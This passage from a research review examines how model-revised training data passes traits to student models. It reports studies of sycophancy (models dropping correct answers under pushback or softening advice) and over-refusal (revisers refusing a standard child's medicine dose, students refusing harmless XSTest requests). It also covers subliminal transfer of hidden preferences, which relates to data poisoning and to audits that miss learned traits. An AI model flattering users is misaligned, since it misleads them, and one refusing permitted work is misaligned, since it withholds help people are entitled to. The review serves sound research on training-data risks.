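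The proof is also harder to apply to text, because a student trained on sampled words doesn't get the teacher's full scores. A single sampled word can push the student the wrong way, and only the average over many samples matches the step in the proof. Filters change that average by removing some samples.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl or dolphin experiments either. A teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, so d is zero. Work by Blank and colleagues helps close this gap. They averaged the difference that a system prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the model's internal activations. This gave them a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the activations to push the model toward a trait. Adding this vector to an unprompted model had much the same effect as the prompt. A fixed addition to the activations resembles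 a small change of parameters, so the theorem's reasoning plausibly extends to prompted teachers, though this is an inference and not part of the proof.

Real pipelines are more likely to satisfy the theorem's assumption that the reviser and student share a starting point than its other assumptions. DeepSeek-V3, which refined reasoning for R1's training data, was trained from the same base model as R1. In Constitutional AI the student was a fresh pretrained model, and if the assistant that revised the answers was trained from that same model, the setup matches the theorem exactly. A model that revises text for an identical copy of itself, without a special prompt, has no difference to pass on by this route. But revisers nearly always have a special prompt, which might affect the wording beyond the requested changes.

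### What in the text carries the preference

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how harmless-looking text can carry a preference. These explanations partly answer different questions, though they are often presented as rivals. Nearly all the experiments behind them use answers written from scratch, mostly number sequences.

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. When they left these positions out of the student's training, most of the effect disappeared. In a paraphrase, such a position might be a choice between "form" and "develop" in a sentence about canyons. Gisler and colleagues did not test whether divergence tokens explain their result.

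Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed a hypothesis called token entanglement to explain how training on numbers could pass on a preference for owls. Under this hypothesis, a model has too few internal dimensions to represent every token in its vocabulary independently, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher model that prefers owls would then write those numbers more often, and a student that learns to write them would become more likely to say "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when students trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, so entanglement can't fully explain the transfer.

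If the teacher favors certain numbers, their frequencies alone should carry the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by replacing every number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random, according to how often the teacher began its sequences with each number. The resampled sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia-160M, a small research model, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B. In still larger chat models, Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues had shuffled the numbers across replies and lost most of the effect. Word counts might therefore reveal part of the signal in some models, but in others it evidently lies in word order.

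Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start from a regularity they call log-linearity. To a good approximation, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a reply is the dot product of two vectors, one depending on the system prompt and the other on the request and reply. A reply about budgeting can therefore fit a prompt about owls slightly better than another reply does, for no reason a reader could see. For a pair of replies, this score measures how much a system prompt s tilts the model toward the chosen one:

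w = [log π(chosen | x, s) − log π(rejected | x, s)] − [log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x)]

A student trained by DPO on the highest-scoring pairs from an existing dataset acquires the trait in the prompt s, even though no model wrote anything under that prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that, unlike the effect with numbers, this effect also occurs in students that differ from the scoring model.

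Revision could produce high-scoring pairs without anyone selecting them. A prompted reviser tends to write text that its prompt makes more likely, so if the revision becomes the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one, the pair's score w will tend to be positive. Feng and colleagues tested something similar, using newly written answers rather than revisions. They paired replies that a model wrote under an owl-loving prompt with replies it wrote without one, and DPO training on those pairs passed on the preference for owls.

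Blank and colleagues looked instead inside the student and found that, during training, it acquires a steering vector that points in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the data, almost none of the preference passed to the student, and when they cancelled it in the trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. A single vector also accounted for most of the effect in the tiger paraphrases, so this is the only mechanism here with direct evidence from rewritten text. It is compatible with divergence tokens, which could be the places where the vector's effect appears in the text.

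One result weakens this account. Blank and colleagues reported that preferences for animals whose vectors fail to steer a model also fail to transfer, and their examples for Qwen2.5-7B included rabbits and frogs. Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for both animals in the same model by choosing different training settings.

### Whether LoRA creates the effect

Those settings are the subject of the sharpest dispute. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves each large matrix of parameters W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

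W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the addition. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 8, A and B have 65,536 in total. Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, and vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. They concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

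Feng and colleagues overturned that conclusion in November. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need much higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, both the fully trained student and the students at every rank acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M. LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier to produce, but the effect doesn't depend on it.

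Feng and colleagues think that the common factor is regularization, meaning anything that keeps training from fitting the data too freely, such as low rank or a penalty on large changes. At rank 128 with 10,000 examples, a student trained without a penalty never named cats, while students with a well-chosen penalty did so about 80% of the time. In DPO, a larger β, which holds the student closer to its frozen copy, also strengthened the effect. They hypothesize that a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of number lists, so a constrained student learns that instead.

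More data also increases how much of the preference students acquire, provided the examples are new. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples acquired less of the preference than students trained for two passes over 25,800. If the same holds for paraphrases as for numbers, Gisler and colleagues, who used only 1,000 original sentences, may have measured a smaller effect than a large revision dataset would produce, as they themselves suspect.

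Ordinary training may produce less transfer, however, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, whereas a developer would choose the one that gave the best predictions on unseen data. When they chose rates as a developer would, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

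The dispute does not affect Nief and colleagues' finding that a preference may appear only in the setting where the student learned it. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, with Qwen's usual system prompt in place. At rank 32, the students named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% of the time without it. An audit that tests a student with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss most of what the student learned.

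None of this settles which kind of training produced the dolphin result, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### What passes between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. The theorem makes this unsurprising, but it shows only that a shared starting point is enough to pull the student toward the teacher. As *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues, it doesn't show that a shared starting point is necessary.

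Tang and colleagues tested this by varying one thing at a time. Their teacher models preferred an animal and wrote only numbers. The team counted a student model as a success if it gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
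| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, successes were far more common than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model, though sharing one makes it far larger. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language, which makes even these modest gains hard to apply to practice.

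Larger models show the same gap. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training.

Blank and colleagues propose that this happens because a steering vector affects a model's output in two ways. Some effects carry meaning, such as more talk of cats, and any model could learn from them. Others are specific to that model's internals, such as a slight tendency to choose certain numbers. Filtering out every mention of cats removes the first kind but leaves the second, and only a student with similar internals can turn those effects back into a preference. In their tests, a vector from OLMo made numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the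 same trait harder to predict.

Prose is more likely than numbers to retain effects of the first kind. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, discuss work framed as data poisoning in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose that kept faint traces of their topic despite filtering. Attitudes to harm also passed between model families in Tang and Yen's experiments, but their paraphrases had to preserve only the final answer.

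Gisler and colleagues did not test a student from another model family, so their dolphin result is weak evidence of what would happen if, for example, GPT revised answers for a Llama student. The number experiments suggest that hidden preferences would mostly not transfer between families. Visible preferences would transfer more easily, since developers rarely filter revisions as strictly as Gisler and colleagues did.

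Tang and colleagues found that when reviser and student do share a base model, questioning the reviser about its preferences can be a misleading way to judge the risk. They trained Pythia teachers to favor bears, using documents that stated the preference either at the start or at the end. Students then learned from their teachers' full probabilities. Both kinds of teacher favored bears about equally when asked, but those trained on statements at the start passed on much less of the preference.

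## Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes a response less accurate. Unlike a preference for owls, which is harmless and easy to test, it can do real harm. It can enter a revision in two ways, because a reviser reads both the user's message and the critique and may defer to either.

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a brother's restaurant and asks whether that is smart. The draft reads: "No. Many new restaurants close, and you could lose everything. Put in only what you can afford to lose." A reviser asked to make this clearer writes: "It's wonderful that you believe in your brother! Restaurants carry some risk, so you may want to keep a little aside." The revision is more agreeable but gives worse advice.

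Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900, and the draft correctly answers 28. The critique states that 1900 was a leap year because it is divisible by four. That is wrong, since a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but the reviser follows the critique and replaces the correct answer with 29.

A student would probably learn different things from these two revisions. The restaurant answer is an example of softening bad news that the student can copy. The February answer teaches a false fact. If the student trains only on the question and the revision, it gets no example of deference, because neither shows that anyone gave in. If DPO pairs that revision with its draft, training also pushes the student away from the draft's correct answer.

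### Whether revisers make text more agreeable

Researchers have measured the tone of rewritten text more often than its agreement with a user. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), models that rephrased physicians' answers to patients made the answers more supportive and less confrontational. On one set of medical questions, GPT-5's rewrites cut the share of very negative answers from 40% to 22%. In the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, models increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. *CLEAR* (2025) found that models made English arguments more negative in tone and one set of German arguments more positive.

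Revisers therefore don't always make text more pleasant. Tone is also a poor measure of sycophancy, since a physician can give the same diagnosis more gently. None of these studies tested whether revision made answers agree more often with users who were wrong.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

The best evidence on how students become sycophantic comes from answers written from scratch. Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then pushed back in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", without naming another answer. OLMo 3's sycophancy rate, the share of cases in which it dropped its correct answer, was 12.5% after SFT and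 31.6% after DPO.

About half of the DPO data consisted of the Qwen pairs mentioned earlier, with Qwen3-32B's answers chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's rejected. The researchers kept those prompts, had other pairs of models write the answers, and trained 15 more students. A student's sycophancy rate tended to rise with

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen answers and s_R is the rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones. If those rates are 40% and 20%, the term is ln 2, or about 0.69. Swapping the two models gives −0.69. Rates of 4% and 2% also give 0.69, because only the ratio counts.

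The formula comes from the DPO loss. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the two models write answer y to a given prompt.

1. Take two answers, a and b, one from each model. The odds that C wrote a and R wrote b, rather than the reverse, are p_C(a)p_R(b) to p_C(b)p_R(a).
2. As a probability, this is σ( ln[p_C(a)/p_R(a)] − ln[p_C(b)/p_R(b)] ).
3. The DPO loss has the same form, with β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] in place of ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. Training therefore favors whatever C writes more often than R does.
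4. If y is "giving in to pushback", the ratio p_C(y)/p_R(y) becomes s_C/s_R.

The last step is an approximation because the training prompts contain almost no pushback. The student would have to generalize from a difference in ordinary answers to how it responds to pushback.

Even so, the term accounted for most of the variation between students (R² = 0.76, correlation 0.83). These are some of the pairs:

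| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Their sycophancy rates | ln(s_C/s_R) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
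| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The paper's text gives 35% for the student in the first row, but its detailed results give 38.1%. A chosen model that gave in 6.7% of the time produced a more sycophantic student than one that gave in 44.9% of the time, because the rejected model in the first case hardly ever gave in. A straight line through all the published pairs rises by roughly 6 points per unit, so a ratio of two to one adds only about 4 points to the student's rate.

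The fifth row does not fit the formula. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its answers over Qwen3-4B's nearly doubled the student's sycophancy rate from the original 12.5%. Reversing the pair lowered the rate to 6.6%. In most of the pairs the larger model is also more sycophantic, so students may partly be responding to a difference in size or quality. The OLMo pair is evidence against size as the whole explanation, because its smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing that model's answers raised the student's rate.

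### How neutral the data was

Blank, Ying and colleagues searched OLMo 3's full DPO dataset for examples that could have taught sycophancy directly. Longer conversations made up only 4% of the dataset, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. A judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

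The sycophancy couldn't be traced to a small group of bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that most closely matched the change in the model's internal activations did not reduce it. Sycophancy grew gradually with the number of randomly selected pairs, and it took at least 75,000 to match the finished DPO model. A developer who sees no flattery in a sample of revisions therefore can't conclude that a student will learn none.

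The contrast within each pair had a larger effect than the chosen answers alone. SFT on the chosen answers raised the student's rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, while six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it to 32–45%. The effect also passed between model families, from Qwen teachers to an OLMo student, unlike the hidden preferences in number sequences. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) later studied the same kind of transfer in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

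### Whether DPO is really to blame

Yang, Zehr and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026). They applied three sycophancy tests to OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 at each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 points. On a test in which users argue against a correct answer, OLMo 3's sycophancy rose from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO.

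The wording of the pushback probably explains much of this disagreement. When Blank, Ying and colleagues named a specific wrong answer in the pushback, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so DPO had almost no room to raise the rate. The same change in wording raised the rate from 0.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 13.6% to 54.0% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers think their results hold because the ranking of models mostly stayed the same, but the formula depends on ratios, and the ratio of Qwen3-32B's rate to Qwen3-0.6B's falls from above 22 to below 1.

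Two other papers give more reason to be cautious about any single sycophancy rate. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models and found that their rankings when the pushback asserted another answer had almost no relation to their rankings when it didn't. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models have no room to reason, sycophancy and genuine self-correction appear as a single tendency to change answers. The test behind the formula allowed only single-letter replies.

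The findings of Yang and colleagues also make SFT data more important to consider. They note that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data for the models they studied, and that they could not measure what the frontier models passed on. Revised answers used for SFT could likewise increase sycophancy in the model trained on them.

### Applying the formula to revisions

If the formula also holds when the revision is chosen and the draft rejected, s_C is the reviser's sycophancy rate and s_R is the drafter's. A reviser with a 40% rate working on drafts from a model with a 20% rate would then push the student toward sycophancy, with a term of 0.69. Swapping the two models would push the student away from sycophancy. If a model revised its own drafts, the term would be zero.

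This step is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The published pairs contained two separate answers, whereas a revision keeps part of its draft. The reviser also works under instructions that may change how readily it agrees, so its rate of agreement in ordinary conversation may be the wrong number to use. The ratio could therefore differ from one even when a model revises its own drafts.

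If the inference is right, a reviser with a low sycophancy rate can still make a student more sycophantic when the drafter's rate is even lower. Having a large model revise a small model's drafts resembles the setup that produced the most sycophantic student in the table.

### Revisers told to remove sycophancy

The undated blog post *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried* describes a small project that tested pairs of this kind. The developer first made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model sycophantic. Qwen2.5-72B then criticized and revised that model's answers under seven principles, such as not changing an answer merely because the user disagrees, which produced 2,683 usable revisions.

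| Model | Combined sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.256 |
| After training to be sycophantic | 0.447 |
| Then SFT on the revisions | 0.348 |
| Or DPO, with revisions chosen and drafts rejected | 0.166 |

Revision can therefore lower a student's sycophancy well below its starting level. The formula also predicts a decrease, because the reviser was less sycophantic than the drafter. But the principles called for less sycophancy, so the result can't show how much the reviser's own disposition contributed.

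The gap between SFT and DPO may also have other causes. DPO updated the model 160 times and SFT 40 times. The median revision was 432 characters long and the median draft 368, so DPO can teach the model to write longer responses, which a judge may prefer. The judge was the same 72B model that wrote the revisions.

The developer also had the sycophantic 8B model revise its own answers to 50 prompts. On the 25 that involved facts, four answers became less sycophantic and none became more so. On the 25 that asked for feedback on the user's work, two became more sycophantic and none became less so. The model flagged 60% of its feedback answers as sycophantic, while the judge flagged 12%. The critiques may have been so unreliable because an opinion of something like a poem can't be checked against facts. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that a sycophantic reviser can correct false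 agreement more easily than flattery.

Telling a model to reword the user's message may also work better than telling it how to answer. Researchers at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had models turn users' statements into questions before answering them. This lowered sycophancy more than telling the models not to be sycophantic.

### Sycophancy passed on through numbers

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tested whether sycophancy can pass between models by subliminal learning, using data that contained no words. They used a 12-layer version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They trained one copy on sycophantic answers until it gave such answers more than 90% of the time, then had it write 10,000 lists of supposedly random numbers. They trained a second copy, the student, first to correct users' mistakes and then on between 100 and 8,000 of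 these lists.

At about 250 lists, the student's sycophancy jumped by more than 50 points to about 94%, and it stayed within about 10 points of that level as the number of lists increased. Its scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities also tended to be lower than those of control students trained on numbers from ordinary GPT-2, especially beyond 500 lists.

The threshold of 250 is weak evidence about revision. Teacher and student came from the same base model, the condition that most favors subliminal learning. A small sentence-similarity model did the scoring, and such a model can easily confuse agreement and denial when they use nearly the same words. The sudden jump also differs from the gradual growth in OLMo 3, which needed tens of thousands of pairs. Vir and Bhatnagar themselves warn that thresholds may shift with the model's size and design.

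### How often a wrong critique spoils a right answer

A critique can make a draft worse only if it objects to something correct and the reviser acts on it. Wrong critiques are common enough to matter. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) found inaccuracies in roughly 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques its researchers read.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, followed every objection to its result. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A critic accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once. Three critics reviewed the same solutions:

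| Critic | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

When Gemini reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 correct answers. It kept 15 of them anyway, and the three it changed all became wrong. In one, the critique argued from a theorem about circles that the count of 17 had to be smaller, and Gemini replaced the correct 17 with 7. The share of all problems spoiled this way is a product of four rates:

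0.52 (draft right) × 18/52 (critic rejects it) × 3/18 (reviser changes it) × 3/3 (new answer wrong) = 0.03

The damage stayed small mainly because Gemini did not follow most of the wrong critiques. If it had followed them all and spoiled each answer, its final score would have fallen below the 52 it reached without review. Prompts that instruct a reviser to follow the critique could therefore do more harm than this experiment found.

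Other experiments found that revisers often ignore critiques, including useful ones. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two ways of organizing a group of Gemma models. Useful critiques changed the next answer only 9% of the time in the setup with the more accurate reviewer, compared with 74% in the other. Following a valid critique can also introduce new faults. *Seq@K* (2026) found revisions that fixed the fault named in the feedback but broke a requirement the earlier answer had met.

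*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that reviewed their own answers or debated copies of themselves. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and test. Fewer than 2% of changes were to answers that had been right, so nearly all the failures replaced one wrong answer with another. That figure is hard to reconcile with a small Llama model's drop in accuracy from 42% to 33% over several rounds of debate.

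### Whether a stronger reviewer helps

In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b found fewer errors than Gemini did, but it helped because it almost never objected to a correct answer. The six-point difference between the two models' final scores could be chance. gpt-oss-20b also came from a different model family, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of ability from the benefit of a second opinion. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, changed no final answer.

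*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) varied the reviser instead of the critic. Five models and a group of people answered questions, then saw an earlier answer and chose, without a critique, whether to change it. On multiple-choice mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, was broadly effective at revising others' answers, and its success depended on how much weaker the original writer was.

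On a task with less clear answers, guessing the star rating behind a film review, all five models made their own guesses worse by revising them. Their squared error rose by 5% to 29%, while people's fell. The models also usually worsened one another's guesses. Tao and colleagues suggest that revision pulled the guesses toward each model's default rating. If so, a reviser can make a good draft worse without deferring to anyone, by shifting the judgments in it toward the reviser's own.

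### Students trained on spoiled drafts

No published experiment appears to have trained students on revisions that wrong critiques had made worse and measured the result. The closest studies removed such revisions or never produced them. *Double-Checker* (2025) trained students on critiques and revisions, but when the first answer was right, its data had a short template after the critique instead of a real revision. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained students on corrections that a checker had verified. The students learned to predict the corrections but did not reliably get better at recovering from errors.

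*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) tested bad critiques by giving three groups of student models the same problems, first answers and target answers, but different critiques: relevant ones, ones taken from unrelated problems, or a fixed sentence calling the answer incorrect. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, all three groups scored between 85.5% and 85.7%. The model scored 85.3% before this training, so there was little room for a difference to appear. More importantly, the irrelevant critiques never altered the target answers, whereas in a real pipeline a wrong critique does harm by changing the text the student trains on.

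When a reviser model gives in to a bad critique of a mathematics solution, developers can limit the damage by discarding revisions with wrong final answers. Advice about a brother's restaurant has no answer to check against, so a revision made worse by a bad critique would more easily stay in the data.

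## Refusal and over-caution

An overcautious reviser makes answers worse by withholding help when no principle requires it to. The result is over-refusal, which means declining or heavily hedging harmless requests. Over-refusal is hard to measure as carry-over from the reviser because many principles do call for refusals, so a student that often refuses may only be doing what its developer wanted.

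### A dose for a child with a fever

In a hypothetical case, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old who weighs 16 kilograms and has a fever. The draft reads: "The usual dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so 240 mg. Wait at least four hours before the next dose, and give no more than four in 24 hours." The revision principle is to remove dangerous advice. One reviser keeps the dose and adds a reminder to check the strength on the bottle. Another writes: "I'm not able to give dosing advice. Please contact a doctor or pharmacist."

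The dose is the standard one, so the principle gives no reason to remove it. The refusal therefore most likely comes from the second reviser's own habits. If the parent had asked how much sleeping medicine would keep the child quiet all day, the same principle would have required a refusal.

Suppose the parent mentions that the child has already had some cold medicine. Many cold medicines contain paracetamol, so another 240 mg could be too much, and the principle does support a change. Either a warning to check the label or a refusal would satisfy the principle, so comparing the revisions with it alone wouldn't show which reviser had acted out of habit.

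To find out why the reviser removed the dose, the developer could give it the same draft with a neutral instruction, such as to make the draft clearer. If the reviser still removes the dose, the principle can't be the cause. The developer could also give the draft and the principle to several other revisers. If most of them keep the dose, the refusal has more to do with the first reviser than with the wording of the principle.

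### Evasiveness and stock phrases in Constitutional AI

An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm, often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable message, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to the people who had judged its answers. They had been told simply to choose the more harmless reply, and an evasive reply is completely harmless.

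Constitutional AI largely avoided the problem. Its revisions were rarely evasive and usually engaged with sensitive topics. The reviser had learned only from judgments of helpfulness, so it had no training in refusing. The revision request in the wifi example was also to remove harmful content, not to decline. Since the reviser's training and the instructions both favored engagement, the result doesn't show which mattered more, but it does show that revising for harmlessness need not fill a dataset with refusals.

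A preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness gave the revisions lower scores with each round. Much of this loss came from the reviser following its instructions, because a pure measure of helpfulness gives compliant replies higher scores even on prompts meant to draw out harmful ones.

The stock reassurance came from the method's second stage, which involves no rewriting. When Bai and colleagues trained the student too long against the judge's choices, higher scores no longer meant better answers. The student became overly harsh or added boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to baiting prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen.

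The researchers reduced the problem partly by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. The judge also became almost certain of one answer when it reasoned in writing before choosing, so they limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%, which gave better results.

No reviser imposed this phrase on the student, so it didn't carry over directly from revision. But it might have started there, because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes occasionally, and this model started as the student trained on revisions.

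### Two small-model replications

*Constitution or Collapse?* applied Anthropic's published principles to Llama 3-8B, which had already been fine-tuned on a public set of GPT-4's answers to general instructions. The model drafted, criticized and revised answers to harmful questions, and was then trained on 10,000 of the results. In a second stage, it wrote two answers to each question, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one, and the model was trained on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

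Attacks from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 42% of the time against the final model, down from 71%. The paper reports this drop as a 40% gain in harmlessness. Its abstract attributes the figure to MT-Bench, but the detailed results attribute it to HEx-PHI. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the model's score fell by just under 10%, from 6.05 to 5.46.

The paper suggests that the MT-Bench score fell because the model may decline toxic questions. But MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, and the score fell by only 0.2 on the first turn and by 1 point on the second. Refusals ought to have lowered both turns' scores, not mainly the second. Some of the loss may instead come from the collapse named in the paper's title, which left the model repeating its polite closing remarks.

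The paper's worked example is better evidence of over-caution. A user asks which bank robbers have been most effective at getting away with it, and the draft lists John Dillinger and others. The critique identifies nothing offensive but flags "most effective" as hinting at admiration, and the revision opens with remarks on the severity of crime rather than with names. In the second stage, the model gives two answers to the same question. One is a refusal, on the grounds that answering would take too much research, and the other is a lecture about robbery. GPT-4o chooses the refusal.

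The instructions explain part of the over-caution. In the critique step, the model had to look for harmful assumptions in the user's words, and in the revision step it had to address them. GPT-4o had to compare the answers for toxicity and bias, so usefulness didn't count. But the principles were Anthropic's, and the revisions in the original work were rarely evasive. The difference could come from the model's size, its earlier training on GPT-4's answers, GPT-4o's preferences or the training mix, which apparently lacked the everyday requests that Bai and colleagues had added. The replication changed all of these at once. It also didn't train a student on another model's revisions of the same drafts, so its results can't show whether the reviser caused the over-caution.

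Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, compared four revisers of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters): Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and R1-Llama, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing the direction in its internal activations that drives refusal. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticized its own answers and rewrote them. They did not train a student on the rewritten answers.

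The revision prompt instructed the model to refuse politely and explain why if the question itself was harmful, so a polite refusal here is an instructed change, whichever model wrote it. But the four models followed the instruction very unevenly. R1-Llama eliminated harmful content in several categories. Llama 3.1 often recognized the harm but added warnings and left the harmful content in place. Gemma and Qwen mostly failed to recognize the harm, and some critiques suggested improvements to harmful answers.

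The same instruction thus produced refusals from one reviser and disclaimers from another reviser of about the same size, and a student would probably learn different habits from each. Suppressing refusals may account for some of the difference, because it damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgment, it lowered the two Llama models' scores by less than a point, but lowered Qwen's from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the score expected from guessing.

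Since all 90 requests were harmful, the experiment can't measure over-refusal. The researchers noticed some while developing the prompts, when critics flagged harmless drafts and revisers changed them. Listing the kinds of harm to look for and asking for a refusal only "if necessary" prevented this. Some over-caution that looks like a reviser's habit may therefore come from a loosely worded prompt.

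### Refusals in open datasets

A student can also pick up refusals and caution from a model its developer never chose as a teacher, if the developer uses an open instruction dataset for drafts or training. Many of these datasets consist of a chat model's answers, including its refusals and disclaimers, such as lines that begin "As an AI language model".

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how this boilerplate affects a student model. They took 256 answers from a publicly available safety dataset, most of which open with a stock refusal and then give a reason. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the answers into several versions, changing as little of the wording as possible. They then mixed each version with 1,024 general instructions and fine-tuned pretrained models on each mixture. This is evidence about rewriting, but because one model rewrote every version, the differences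 between students come mainly from the instructions it was given, not from its habits.

They tested the students partly on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Content of the safety answers | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% | 2%, 2% |
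| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| The reason, then the stock refusal | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| The reason alone | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| A reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

A student trained on the usual format refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised caution when handling one. The student trained on reasons alone gave the steps. Safety answers were only a fifth of the training data, but in the usual format they made the student refuse or hedge on most of the harmless requests. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, answering 49% of the XSTest requests after training on the usual format and 75% after training on reasons alone. Removing the stock refusals made the first student slightly more likely to answer harmful requests on one of the two tests.

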